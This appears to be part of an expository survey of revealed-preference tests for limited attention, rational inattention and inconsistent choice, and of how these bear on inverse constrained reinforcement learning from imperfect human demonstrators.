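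Akgün and Gerasimou applied the method to two online experiments that Manzini ran on a social network for knitters. In one, 277 people chose among four knitted dresses, from every menu of two or more. In the other, 336 people chose among five ponchos, but only from menus of two, four or five. A single ranking explained the choices of 70% of people in the first experiment and 50% in the second. The table covers the other 82 and 167 people, and compares them with 10,000 simulated random choosers for each experiment.

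| | Shortlisting | Limited attention | Overwhelming choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dresses: people who fit exactly | 5% | 91% | 62% |
| Dresses: random choosers who fit | 1% | 37% | 35% |
| Dresses: median surviving versions per person | 32 | 8 | 12 |
| Ponchos: people who fit exactly | 10% | 100% | 62% |
| Ponchos: random choosers who fit | 0.3% | 100% | 21% |
| Ponchos: median surviving versions per person | 512 | 60 | 60 |

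Limited attention scored highest on the dresses by Selten's measure of predictive success. It scored zero on the ponchos because it fitted every random chooser as well as every participant. Shortlisting explained few people's choices, but it had 16 exact fits in the poncho experiment, where random choice would have produced fewer than one on average.

For the dresses, discarding the unnecessary departures cut the number of versions of limited attention from an average of 1,932 per person to about 8. For two people only one version remained, which is the most informative result these models can give. Usually, though, a tester who accepts the model still has to choose among several rankings or patterns of attention.

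I think the most useful comparison is with a model in which people follow a single ranking but make a few mistakes. Of the people whose dress choices fit no single ranking, 68% were one choice away from fitting one, and 80% of those whose poncho choices fit none were at most two away. Random choosers rarely came so close. For most of these people, only one ranking fit best. By contrast, no individual's exact fit to either attention model was unusual enough to rule out random choice. The experiments therefore support the view that most of these people were maximising with occasional slips better than they support any particular account of what they overlooked.

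### Menus that the tester did not observe

The poncho experiment skipped all the menus of three, and de Clippel and Rozen (2021) explain in *Bounded rationality and limited data sets* why gaps like this can produce a false pass. Suppose a theory holds that a person always takes an option that nothing else on the menu beats. The commuter's choices on the first three days seem to fit this theory if the bicycle beats the bus, the bus beats the taxi and the taxi beats the bicycle. But when all three are available, every option loses to another, so she has nothing to choose under the theory. Her three choices therefore can't be part of any complete pattern of behaviour that the theory allows.

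Ordinary rational choice doesn't have this problem. Once a tester finds a ranking that fits the observed menus, the same ranking supplies a choice from every other menu. Bounded-rationality models give no such guarantee. De Clippel and Rozen illustrate this for limited attention with six observed choices:

| Menu | a, e | e, f | a, b, d | a, d, e | b, d, e | b, e, f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
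| Choice | e | f | d | a | b | e |

If the tester applies the attention condition only among these six menus, the data pass. The contradiction involves the menu of b and d, which nobody observed:

1. Removing d from the menu of a, d and e changes the choice from a to e. The person was therefore considering d, and prefers a to d.
2. Removing b from the menu of b, e and f changes the choice from e to f, so she also prefers e to b.
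3. She took d from the menu of a, b and d. Since she prefers a, she must have been ignoring it, so removing it would leave her considering the same options in the menu of b and d.
4. She took b from the menu of b, d and e. Since she prefers e, she was ignoring that, and removing it would also leave her considering the same options in the menu of b and d.
5. She therefore considers the same options in both of those three-option menus. But she took d from one and b from the other, which is impossible.

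Akgün and Gerasimou applied the limited-attention condition only at the menus people had seen. The 100% fit on the poncho data may therefore be too high, though that result was already uninformative. The dress data don't have this weakness because people chose from every menu.

A correct test checks whether the observed choices extend to a complete set of choices that the model allows. De Clippel and Rozen showed that this is as easy to check for overwhelming choice as for rational choice. For limited attention and shortlisting, it is NP-hard in general, but a tester can make it easy by collecting the right menus. For limited attention, whenever the choices from two menus conflict, the data should include the menu of options common to both. For shortlisting, the data should include every pair, plus every triple whose pairwise choices form a cycle. This is far more practical than collecting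 choices from every menu, since ten options make 1,013 menus of two or more.

### When attention has a price

In the models so far, attention follows a fixed pattern. Rational inattention treats it as another choice, in which people look more closely when better information is worth the effort. Testing this requires tasks where the best action depends on a fact the person has to find out, such as whether a screen shows more red dots or more blue ones. The tester knows the answer and records how often the person chooses each action when there are more red dots and when there are more blue ones.

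Caplin and Dean (2014), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, found two conditions that such data satisfy exactly when some cost of attention explains them:

- No improving action switches (NIAS): given how often each state held when the person chose an action, no other action would have paid more on average.
- No improving attention cycles (NIAC): the person's total payoff would not rise if she exchanged the attention she paid to different tasks.

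The tester can't see the subject's attention, but the subject's choices show the least she must have known. If the screen was mostly red on two thirds of the occasions when she answered "red", she had at least enough information to be right that often. Anything else she knew could only have helped her on another task, so a calculation based on this minimum does not overstate what she would have gained from a swap.

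Suppose red and blue are equally likely. Task 1 pays 10 euros for a correct "red" and 20 for a correct "blue", while task 2 pays 10 for either. Whatever the colour, a person answers correctly two thirds of the time on task 1 and three quarters of the time on task 2. She only just passes NIAS, because when she answers "red" on task 1 she earns $\tfrac23 \times 10$, or 6.67 euros, on average, and switching to "blue" would earn the same amount, $\tfrac13 \times 20$.

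For NIAC, we calculate what each level of attention would earn on each task:

| | Attention she paid on task 1 | Attention she paid on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average pay on task 1 | 10.00 | 11.25 |
| Average pay on task 2 | 6.67 | 7.50 |

She earned $10 + 7.50 = 17.50$ euros. With her attention swapped, she would have earned $11.25 + 6.67 = 17.92$ euros, so she fails the test. She looked harder where looking was worth less, and no single cost of attention subtracted from her pay can explain that.

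This test has the same form as the earlier test for an unknown cost with a different cap for each task. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy proved this by replacing each option with a way of paying attention. Let $J_k(\alpha_j)$ be the average pay on task $k$ with the attention from task $j$. The condition is that there are positive numbers $c_k$ and $\lambda_k$ with

$$c_j - c_k - \lambda_k\big(J_k(\alpha_j) - J_k(\alpha_k)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every pair of tasks } j \text{ and } k .$$

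NIAC is the stricter case in which every $\lambda_k$ is 1, much as some constraint learners use a shared penalty. In the example, the inequalities require $c_2 - c_1$ to be at least $1.25\lambda_1$ and at most $0.83\lambda_2$. This is impossible when both multipliers are 1 but possible when $\lambda_2$ is at least $1.5\lambda_1$. The larger $\lambda_2$ could mean that a euro mattered more to her on the second task.

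Some natural assumptions about the cost of attention are untestable. Caplin and Dean showed that if any cost function fits the data, so does one in which better information never has a lower cost and inattention has zero cost.

### Experiments with balls, shapes and angles

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of 100 balls and asked whether 49 or 51 were red. There was no time limit, so participants could have counted. In one experiment, a correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points, and participants faced each reward 50 times. Each point gave a one per cent chance of winning \$40. Here NIAS requires people to give each answer at least as often when it is right as when it is wrong, and NIAC requires that accuracy never fall as the reward rises. For 81% of participants, there was no significant violation of either condition.

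That is a fairly weak test, as Dean and Neligh acknowledged, because a person whose accuracy never changed would satisfy both conditions. Average accuracy did rise, from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. If we treat the averages as one person's, the extra attention behind this gain would have earned her about 0.4 points at the lowest reward, where she didn't use it, and about 8 at the highest, where she did. The cost of that attention must therefore lie between about 0.4 and 8 points.

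Applied work usually assumes a more specific cost, proportional to the information a person gains as measured by Shannon's entropy. In this experiment, that assumption implies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{\kappa} ,$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, $r$ is the reward and $\kappa$ is the price of information. This is the Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1/\kappa$, so the experiment also tests the noise model that many constraint learners use. An accuracy of 67% at 5 points would imply more than 99% at 40 points. The actual figure was 71%. Averaging over different people could exaggerate the gap, but Dean and Neligh found that individuals also typically responded less than the formula predicts. A learner that estimated $\beta$ from low-stakes demonstrations would expect far too few mistakes when more was at stake.

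Another of their experiments separates rational inattention from random utility. Participants could take a sure 50 points or a second option that, in one version, gave 40 points if 49 balls were red and 55 if 51 were. The 5 extra points were hardly worth the effort of counting. The researchers then added a third option, which gave 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing if 51 were. This made counting worthwhile, and anyone who found 51 red balls should then choose the second option. Adding the third option did make people more likely to choose the second. No random utility model with fixed information allows this, because in such a model a new option can never make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

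A person's attention might instead have a fixed limit, which she can redirect but not expand. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact test of this. If what a person learned on one task would have earned her more on another than she actually earned there, her attention doesn't have a fixed limit, because she was capable of learning it. In the ball experiment, people earned an average of 3.34 points when the reward was 5, but would have earned 3.55 with the accuracy they achieved when the reward was 40.

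Caplin and colleagues rejected a fixed limit for that task, for counting dots, and for judging which of two shapes was more common. They could not reject it when people checked equations or estimated angles. The equation task had only two levels of reward, and people were already right more than 80% of the time at the lower one. For angles, trying harder may not help much. Because the results differ by task, a tester should vary the stakes before treating a demonstrator's perception as a fixed limit.

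People can also respond to incentives without responding optimally. In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make attention easier. People would pay more when the reward for accuracy was higher, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had known how much effort attention took them. Experience and feedback did not necessarily remove this bias. People can thus pass NIAS and NIAC while misjudging how much effort a task will take.

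### Deciding when to stop looking

Drivers at a junction look, look again, and pull out when they are sure enough, rather than choosing an amount of attention all at once. Caplin and Dean proved that NIAS and NIAC remain exact when people gather information in steps and the tester sees only the final choice.

*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2020) develops this into a method for learning the penalties behind such decisions. The learner observes one decision maker in several environments. The quality of each look and the penalty for waiting stay the same, but the penalty for a wrong final decision changes, as it might between a dry road and an icy one. The learner knows whether a car was coming and what the driver did, but not what she saw.

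Let $\mu_m$ be her strategy in environment $m$, and $J(\mu, s)$ the expected total cost of strategy $\mu$ when the costs of the final decision are $s$. The method looks for costs $s_1, s_2, \dots$ such that

$$J(\mu_m, s_m) \le J(\mu_n, s_m) \quad \text{for every pair of environments } m \text{ and } n .$$

If no such costs exist, she was not stopping optimally. If they do exist, the method returns all of them. The comparison covers only the strategies she used, so it can't detect a better one that she never tried. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy also derived bounds on how often the test is wrong when observations are limited.

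This approach suits constraint learning because it separates caution from poor information. A driver who waits a long time on an icy road may think a collision there would be worse, or may see less well in winter. The method assumes that her eyesight doesn't change with the season. If it does, the learner will attribute some of her difficulty in seeing to her values.

### Norms that depend on the menu

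People can also seem inconsistent because they follow a rule about the menu itself. In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen described a guest who politely declines the last apple in a bowl but would take one if there were two. If "an apple" means the same thing both times, her choices contradict each other, even though she has noticed every option and isn't confused.

The procedures above handle her choices badly. She takes nothing when either apple is there alone but takes an apple when both are there, so shortlisting can't explain her choices. The attention models can, but only with an assumption such as that she overlooks an apple when it is the only one. A learner that believed this might point out an apple she had already noticed.

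A better response is to describe the options differently. Taking the last apple and taking an apple while leaving one for somebody else are different acts, and distinguishing them removes the contradiction. "Never take the last piece" is then an ordinary constraint that varies by a stated rule, but a learner can find it only if the data include how many apples were in the bowl.

The danger is that a tester can rescue any choices in this way. Suppose the guest sees bowls of one, two and three identical apples on different days, and each time takes one or nothing. There are eight possible patterns of choice. If she is never indifferent, the number that pass depends on the description:

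| What counts as the same act | Patterns that pass |
|---|---|
| Taking an apple | 2 of 8 |
| Taking the last apple; taking one and leaving some | 4 of 8 |
| Taking an apple from a bowl of one, of two or of three | 8 of 8 |

With the second description, she still fails the test if she takes an apple from a bowl of two but not from a bowl of three. With the third, no act is ever available twice, so no two choices can conflict and any behavior passes.

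A tester should therefore redescribe the options only with features that the person could perceive and care about, the same standard a feature must meet to be used in a constraint. The feature should also recur across menus, so that the new description makes predictions. If the guest follows a rule against taking last pieces, for example, she should leave the last biscuit too. A tester who thinks of the feature only after a failure has to test it on new choices.

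Sometimes the menu matters because the person learns something from it. In another of Sen's examples, a guest accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea but would go home if offered a choice of tea or cocaine. Her ranking of tea and going home may depend only on what kind of host she has. The tester should record what the guest could infer about the host and can use other facts to confirm it.

The same test applies to a driver who is willing to speed but never wants to be the fastest on the road. Her top speed varies with the traffic, so she fails a test for a fixed speed limit. If we describe each choice by whether it would make her the fastest, thousands of recorded moments could refute the resulting rule, whereas no recording could refute a rule that describes each choice as the right speed for that particular moment.

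## Learning values from people whose behaviour fails the test

Suppose that in ten recorded trips on the same motorway, the driver stayed 20 metres behind the car in front on five and 40 metres behind on the other five. Every driver would have gained by following more closely, so no single minimum gap explains all ten trips. A typical ICRL algorithm would still return a minimum gap, which would be 20 metres at most because the algorithm can't forbid anything a demonstrator did. A car that obeyed it might follow at 20 metres with a passenger who never accepts less than 40.

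### Finding the cause of a failure

What a learner should do with these recordings depends on why they failed.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The drivers have different limits | Test each driver's trips separately; if each driver passes alone, pooling caused the failure |
| The limit changed | Put one driver's trips in date order and look for a date that separates the two gaps |
| The record lacks a feature | Look for something that differed between the trips, such as rain, and test the new rule on fresh trips |
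| The controls got in the way | Have the same person repeat the task with different controls |
| The driver has no stable limit | Have her repeat one task in the same conditions over several weeks |

Dates are easy to check. Suppose one driver made all ten trips. If the trips with 40-metre gaps all came before those with 20-metre gaps, or all came after them, she probably changed her limit, because a random order would separate the two groups perfectly only 2 times in 252. The same calculation works for rain or traffic. But a tester who looks through 20 irrelevant features, each of which divides the trips five and five, has about a 15% chance of finding one that separates the groups perfectly, so the new rule needs to be tested on fresh trips.

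Controls matter most when people demonstrate a task by operating a robot. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm with a joystick that moves it along only some of its axes at a time. The operator has to keep switching modes, so she moves the arm in slow, separate segments instead of the one smooth motion the robot could make. If she guides the arm by hand on some tasks and uses the joystick on others, the test may count the smooth motions as options she rejected while using the joystick. If she uses the joystick throughout, every recorded motion was possible with it, so the demonstrations may well pass.

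A tester can never prove that a person has no stable limit, because some unrecorded feature might explain the variation. Repeating a task gives the best evidence. If the gap a driver leaves varies as much over ten trips on one stretch of road in the same conditions as it does across different roads, adding features is unlikely to explain the variation.

### Splitting people into consistent groups

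When each person's demonstrations pass the test but the pooled demonstrations fail, a tester can divide the people into the fewest groups that each pass. For a fixed constraint with a known reward, every conflict involves just two demonstrations. The tester can therefore draw each person as a point, join any two people whose demonstrations conflict, and colour the points so that joined points have different colours. Each colour is a group that passes, so using the fewest possible colours gives the fewest groups.

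With GARP, checking pairs of people is not enough. If three different shoppers had made the three purchases in the courier's circle, any two of them would have been compatible, but the three together would have violated GARP. Ian Crawford and Krishna Pendakur used the smallest number of GARP-consistent groups in 2012 as a count of the types of consumer in a dataset. Seror (2026), in *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences*, replaces that single division with many random ones:

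1. Draw one or more choices at random from each person's record.
2. Take the people in random order. Add each to the first group whose pooled choices still satisfy GARP, or start a new group if there is none.
3. Repeat many times and record how often each pair of people lands in the same group.

In the grocery records of 480 US households, the choices drawn from two households were compatible 99% of the time on average, but the two households were in the same group only 37% of the time. In an experiment with 686 people choosing between lotteries, the difference between these two rates was 38 percentage points with one choice per person and 94 points with ten.

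These results show that comparing people in pairs can hide a lot of conflict, but they don't measure how much people's tastes differ. A group with hundreds of purchases has many more chances to contain a cycle than a pair does. Slips also put people in different groups, and two people with identical preferences can end up in different groups because of a conflict with a third person. Seror warns that the figure for each pair depends on the rule for forming groups, although the broad patterns were similar under different rules. The method also assumes that each person's preferences are stable. It works with any testable condition, including cost minimisation by firms, so a tester could use WAPM to group demonstrators by their limits instead of by their preferences.

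Splitting demonstrations into groups can let random behaviour pass the test. A driver who rolls a die before each trip to choose a gap of 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 metres will pass with five groups of trips, however many trips she makes. A tester should therefore divide people rather than trips wherever possible, and sort them using only half of each person's demonstrations. If the groups are real, the other half should also pass when pooled in the same groups, and should do so more often than random choices would. The die-rolling driver fails this kind of check because knowing one trip's group does not help predict the next trip's group.

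### One shared limit and several goals

People who obey the same limit may still want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* handles this by assuming a fixed number of types of demonstrator, each with its own reward $R_k$ and share of the population $\pi_k$. A trajectory $\tau$ then has probability

$$P(\tau \mid C) = \mathbb{1}_C(\tau) \sum_k \pi_k \, \frac{\exp(R_k(\tau))}{Z_k(C)} ,$$

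where every type shares the forbidden set $C$. The algorithm estimates which type produced each trajectory, refits each type's reward, adds the forbidden states that most increase the likelihood, and repeats.

In the main experiment, two simulated experts crossed a grid towards the same goal. One liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 unlabelled trajectories. On a grid of 25 squares, its mean squared error in recovering the constraint was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for the method of McPherson and colleagues and 0.36 for the neural-network method from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. If each square is either forbidden or allowed, these errors are equivalent to less than one wrong square, about six, and nine, respectively.

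However, separating the experts seems to have contributed little to the improvement. In an appendix, the researchers compare 50 runs of the algorithm with one type to 50 runs with two. The average error was 0.027 with one type and 0.023 with two, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The gain more likely came from the algorithm learning a reward from the data, which the older methods don't do.

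The method would also do poorly on the ten motorway trips because it assumes that everyone shares the same limit, so it can't detect that two drivers have different ones. It considers forbidding only states that nobody visited, so if anyone slips into the water even once, it can never forbid that square. It also marked some dry squares as forbidden because neither expert had a reason to go there. The user has to choose the number of types in advance, and the method doesn't cover soft constraints.

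### What goes wrong when a learner ignores the failure

A learner that ignores a failed test uses a wrong model of how people behave. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when such errors are harmless to reward inference. In their framework, the learner assumes that a person with reward $R$ follows the policy $f(R)$, but she actually follows $g(R)$. The learner sees $g(R)$ and returns some reward $\hat R$ with $f(\hat R) = g(R)$. The error is harmless if $\hat R$ always has the same best policies as $R$, or, by a stricter standard, if it always ranks all policies in the same order.

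A learner that assumes strict optimality can't tolerate any error in its model of the person, even by the weaker standard. Such a learner assumes that people take all of the best actions and no others, so it infers a reward under which the observed actions are exactly the best ones. If the true reward has the same best actions, the person was behaving optimally and the model contained no error.

The Boltzmann model does better. By the weaker standard, it tolerates any behaviour in which the person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often, but by the stricter standard it tolerates only a wrong value of $\beta$. For example, suppose a driver takes the faster of two routes 95% of the time. A strict-optimality learner infers that the routes are equally good, since she uses both. A Boltzmann learner correctly infers that the faster one is better, whatever $\beta$ it assumes.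 But if she takes the slower route 60% of the time out of habit, the Boltzmann learner infers that she likes it better.

None of the standard models tolerates even a slight error in the discount factor or in the probabilities of moving between states. To see why for discounting, take any function $\Phi$ of the state and add $\hat\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward at each step. With discount factor $\hat\gamma$, these additions cancel along every path except for a constant that depends on the start, so a learner that assumes $\hat\gamma$ can't tell from behaviour whether they are present. If the real discount factor is $\gamma$, they leave behind

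$$(\hat\gamma - \gamma) \sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^{t-1}\, \Phi(s_t) .$$

The first factor may be tiny, but $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.98 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, each visit to that state adds a spurious reward of 10 before discounting. Skalse and Abate measured the error on a scale where 0 means that two rewards rank policies identically and 1 is the greatest possible distance. With a wrong discount factor, however close to the right one, they could not guarantee an error below 0.5, the point at which two rewards are nearly unrelated.

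These are worst cases, because an algorithm that favours small or simple rewards may never choose one with an enormous $\Phi$, even though the data allow it. Skalse and Abate also cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found in experiments that a wrong behavioural model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that a more accurate model reduced them. The theory also doesn't cover environments with constraints. When the reward is known, as in most ICRL, the learner cannot add $\Phi$ to it.

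But the weakness of strict optimality carries over. Suppose a driver who accepts a 20-metre gap keeps 45 metres on one trip because she is daydreaming. A learner that assumes she always does the best she is allowed to must conclude that every shorter gap was forbidden on that trip. If the limit is fixed, that conclusion contradicts her other trips. If the limit can vary, the learner may wrongly attribute the longer gap to the weather or the traffic.

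### Making room for imperfect demonstrators

Soft constraints require the smallest change to existing methods. A limit that has to hold only on average can accommodate a driver who alternates between gaps of 20 and 40 metres, for example by requiring an average gap of 30. This helps when single trips conflict but average behaviour is consistent. It doesn't help when someone's average behaviour fails the pairwise test, because that test already covers soft constraints. A soft limit also treats lapses as permitted behaviour. If a driver tailgates on one trip in ten and regrets it every time, a limit fitted to all her trips lets the machine tailgate just as often.

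Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep lapses separate from permission by asking how good each demonstrator is. For each demonstrator $k$, someone declares a number $\epsilon_k$, the most by which that person's return could fall short of the best possible. The method then keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators are within their declared limits. Let $d_k$ be demonstrator $k$'s visit frequencies, scaled to sum to 1. A reward $r$ belongs to the set if there are state values $v$ such that

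$$(1-\gamma)\,\mu_0^\top v - r^\top d_k \le \epsilon_k \ \text{ for every } k, \qquad M^\top v \ge r ,$$

where $\mu_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting states and the matrix $M$ encodes the dynamics. The second condition makes $v$ at least as high as the best value a policy could achieve from each state. The first requires the demonstrator's return to be within $\epsilon_k$ of that.

Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of candidate rewards. Kim and colleagues proved that, with enough variety among the demonstrators, the method can find rewards under which the truly best policy is optimal, even if no demonstrator comes close to it. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each simulated demonstrator knew only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the shortfall of the truly optimal policy under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a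 maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method fitted the pooled behaviour of demonstrators who mostly missed the shortcuts.

They also trained a small language model on arithmetic tasks with five tools, using simulated demonstrators who could each use one tool. The learned model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, below the 50% expected by chance.

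The method's main weakness is its reliance on declared bounds, which exclude the true reward if they are too small and exclude very little if they are too large. Kim and colleagues suggest tuning unknown bounds by starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually. The set of rewards never becomes empty, even when the bounds are wrong, because a constant reward makes every policy optimal and so always belongs to it. A learner should therefore test consistency separately. The method also infers rewards, not constraints, although Chou and colleagues used $\delta$ in a similar way to allow for imperfect demonstrators when inferring unsafe regions.

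### Modelling the bias itself

If people depart from the best choice in a predictable way, a learner can include that departure in its model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and steps of a day, a person prefers 100 dollars now to 110 tomorrow. She also prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes, she switches to the 100 dollars.

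In their examples, two people walking to dinner would both rather eat at a vegetarian café than at a doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes the doughnut shop, and gives in to temptation when she reaches the shop. Beth foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it. The model infers each person's preferences, beliefs and degree of discounting together, by calculating how probable the observed walk would be under each combination.

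In a third example, a person eats doughnuts on two evenings and goes to the café on one. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. The richer model reverses this conclusion, but only narrowly, with a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café. Evans and colleagues also showed 120 people earlier evenings that suggested Alice and Beth preferred the café, then asked them to explain the pair's walks. Participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for both. This is good evidence that the model's inferences match people's in these cases, but it doesn't show that those inferences are correct.

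Beth's walk would mislead a constraint learner. Given her goal of reaching the café quickly, it would infer that the street past the doughnut shop was off limits. In a sense the street was off limits to Beth, because the doughnuts would have tempted her, but a robot collecting her dinner could safely take that shorter route.

A model of bias can only account for the biases on its list. If a restaurant on Beth's route might be closed without her knowing, that could also explain her walk, and the model has to divide its confidence between the explanations. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that any such list depends on current psychology and may omit something important. Learning the biases from the data doesn't solve this by itself, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest starting from resource rationality,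 the theory that many apparent errors come from a sensible use of limited time and thought. A habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. The theory gives the learner reason to expect some mistakes more than others and to trust decisions that people took longer over. But saving effort doesn't explain every lapse, and it is hard to explain Alice's doughnut that way.

### Keeping only what no choice contradicts

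*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way for economists to judge what makes people better off without explaining why their choices are inconsistent or guessing at hidden goals. Under its rule, $x$ is better than $y$ for a person if she never chooses $y$ when $x$ is available. If she sometimes chooses $x$ and sometimes $y$ when both are available, the rule doesn't rank them.

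The commuter chose the bicycle over the bus, the bus over the taxi, and the taxi over the bicycle. When all three were available, she chose the bicycle. The rule keeps the first two comparisons because she never took the bus when she could have cycled, or the taxi when she could have taken the bus. It drops the comparison between the bicycle and the taxi because she chose each when the other was available.

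These verdicts can never form a circle if the data include a choice from every possible menu. If they did, then whichever option the person chose from the menu of all the options in the circle, the verdicts would imply that she never chooses it when some other option on that menu is available, which is a contradiction. Without the fourth day, though, the commuter's choices would have produced a circle. Demonstrations rarely cover every menu, so a learner has to check for circles.

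Suppose a driver can always choose a gap of 15, 20, 40 or 60 metres, and sometimes keeps 20 and sometimes 40. The rule then ranks 20 above 15 and 40 above 60, but it does not rank 20 against 40. A cautious machine could keep a gap between 20 and 40 metres and ask about gaps outside that range.

It is hard to decide which choices to count. A person may choose one thing in advance and another in the moment, and Bernheim and Rangel note that the choices alone don't show which is the better guide. They let an analyst exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but only with a justification for each. They concede that choice might be nearly useless as a guide if inconsistency were common enough across the situations people face. Their evidence is a set of theorems, one of which shows that the rule comes close to ordinary welfare analysis when departures from consistency are small.

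### Asking, or declining to infer

A tester can turn each conflict found by a failed test into a question, for example by showing a driver two of her own trips and asking which she would want a machine to copy, and why. Her answer may reveal the missing feature ("it was my daughter's first time on a motorway"), or she may disown one of the trips. Guzmán and colleagues found that people's judgements about a war dilemma satisfied GARP, so answers can be coherent even on hard subjects. But people may also invent reasons, say what sounds responsible, or form a view only because someone asked. The tester should therefore ask about the same conflict twice, in different words and some weeks apart, and test the answers for consistency.

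If none of this produces a stable limit, the learner can decline to infer one and instead use a legal or expert limit, or leave the decision to a person. This is often the right choice when an error could injure someone, but the machine still needs some rule, and that rule will come from someone other than the demonstrators. Refusing to learn from inconsistent people may also exclude some groups more than others. In the Dutch experiment by Choi and colleagues, older and less educated people had lower consistency scores, so a strict cut-off would have given more weight to the young and educated.

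### Whether inconsistency is error

All these responses leave open what an inconsistency is. If people have a stable reward and stable limits but follow them imperfectly, a learner should try to infer both despite the mistakes. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, regrets smoking and wishes to quit. A model that treated each cigarette as an expression of her values would predict her behaviour well but serve her badly. Economists and philosophers have also long argued that inconsistent preferences are faulty because others can exploit them. A trader can take money from the shopper who made the two fruit purchases. Andrews reports that Chadwick and colleagues constructed the same kind of trades against language models in 2025.

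Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that people may not have a complete preference ordering to learn. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values when they face a choice, and that some values have no common scale. Their example is a person who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor find them equally good. If she has to make such choices repeatedly, she may choose differently each time without making a mistake. They cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 in which people had incomplete preferences of this kind.

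They also give "reward plus constraints" a smaller role. In their account, a person evaluates the options by several values, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then acts. One way to weigh them is to maximise one value while keeping another within a range. A constraint learned from her behaviour would then describe how she handled a conflict in one setting, and she might handle the same conflict differently elsewhere. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, describes a growing number of philosophers who doubt that aligning a machine with people's preferences is enough to align it with their values.

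Defenders of the simpler model can reasonably reply that a machine has to act even when its user's values conflict, and that a reward with constraints at least gives it a definite instruction that people can inspect. They can also point out that a failed test is weak evidence that someone's values lack a common scale, because ordinary slips produce the same failures. Most of the knitters who chose inconsistently among dresses were one choice away from a consistent ranking, which looks much more like carelessness than a conflict of values.

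The two sides are closer on narrow tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning where people are willing to trade one value off against another, as they probably are with a courier's load or a driver's following distance. They object to extending it to a general-purpose assistant, which they think should follow standards that the people affected have agreed on for that role.

Evidence can sometimes help decide between the two views. A smoker usually disowns one of her conflicting choices, while someone torn between freedom and security may defend both. Adding a bonus to one option can also help. If a person is close to indifferent and makes random slips, a small bonus should make her choose that option slightly more often, and a larger bonus should have a larger effect. If the options have no common scale for her, her choices may hardly change until the bonus is very large.

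### Consistent limits that belong to someone else, or are bad

Demonstrations that pass the test may still reveal a limit that comes from the equipment rather than the person. For example, an operator who always uses the same joystick will consistently appear to prefer slow, segmented movements. Li and colleagues built a learner that rewards progress towards the goal instead of copying the operator's actions. On a real robot arm, it picked up an object and put it down in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot trained to imitate the demonstrations.

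The opposite mistake would be worse. If the operator had moved slowly because the object was fragile, a robot that attributed the slowness to the joystick would move faster and break the object. Both explanations fit the same recordings, so the tester has to change the controls and see whether the slowness remains. Employers, speed cameras and habit can also produce stable limits. A van driver whose company caps her speed at 100 kilometres an hour will pass a test for a fixed limit, and only trips in her own car could show whether she would choose that limit herself.

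Consistency also doesn't make a limit good. Andrews points out that if a language model's choices satisfy the axioms, some objective explains them, but that objective "could be terrible". The paper cites work by Mazeika and colleagues, who found in 2025 that larger models mostly satisfied the axioms of expected utility but sometimes had unappealing goals. The same is true of people. A landlord who turns away every applicant of a particular religion, whatever rent they offer, has a hard constraint. His decisions would pass the test for a fixed constraint, and an ICRL algorithm could learn the rule from them and apply it to every future applicant.
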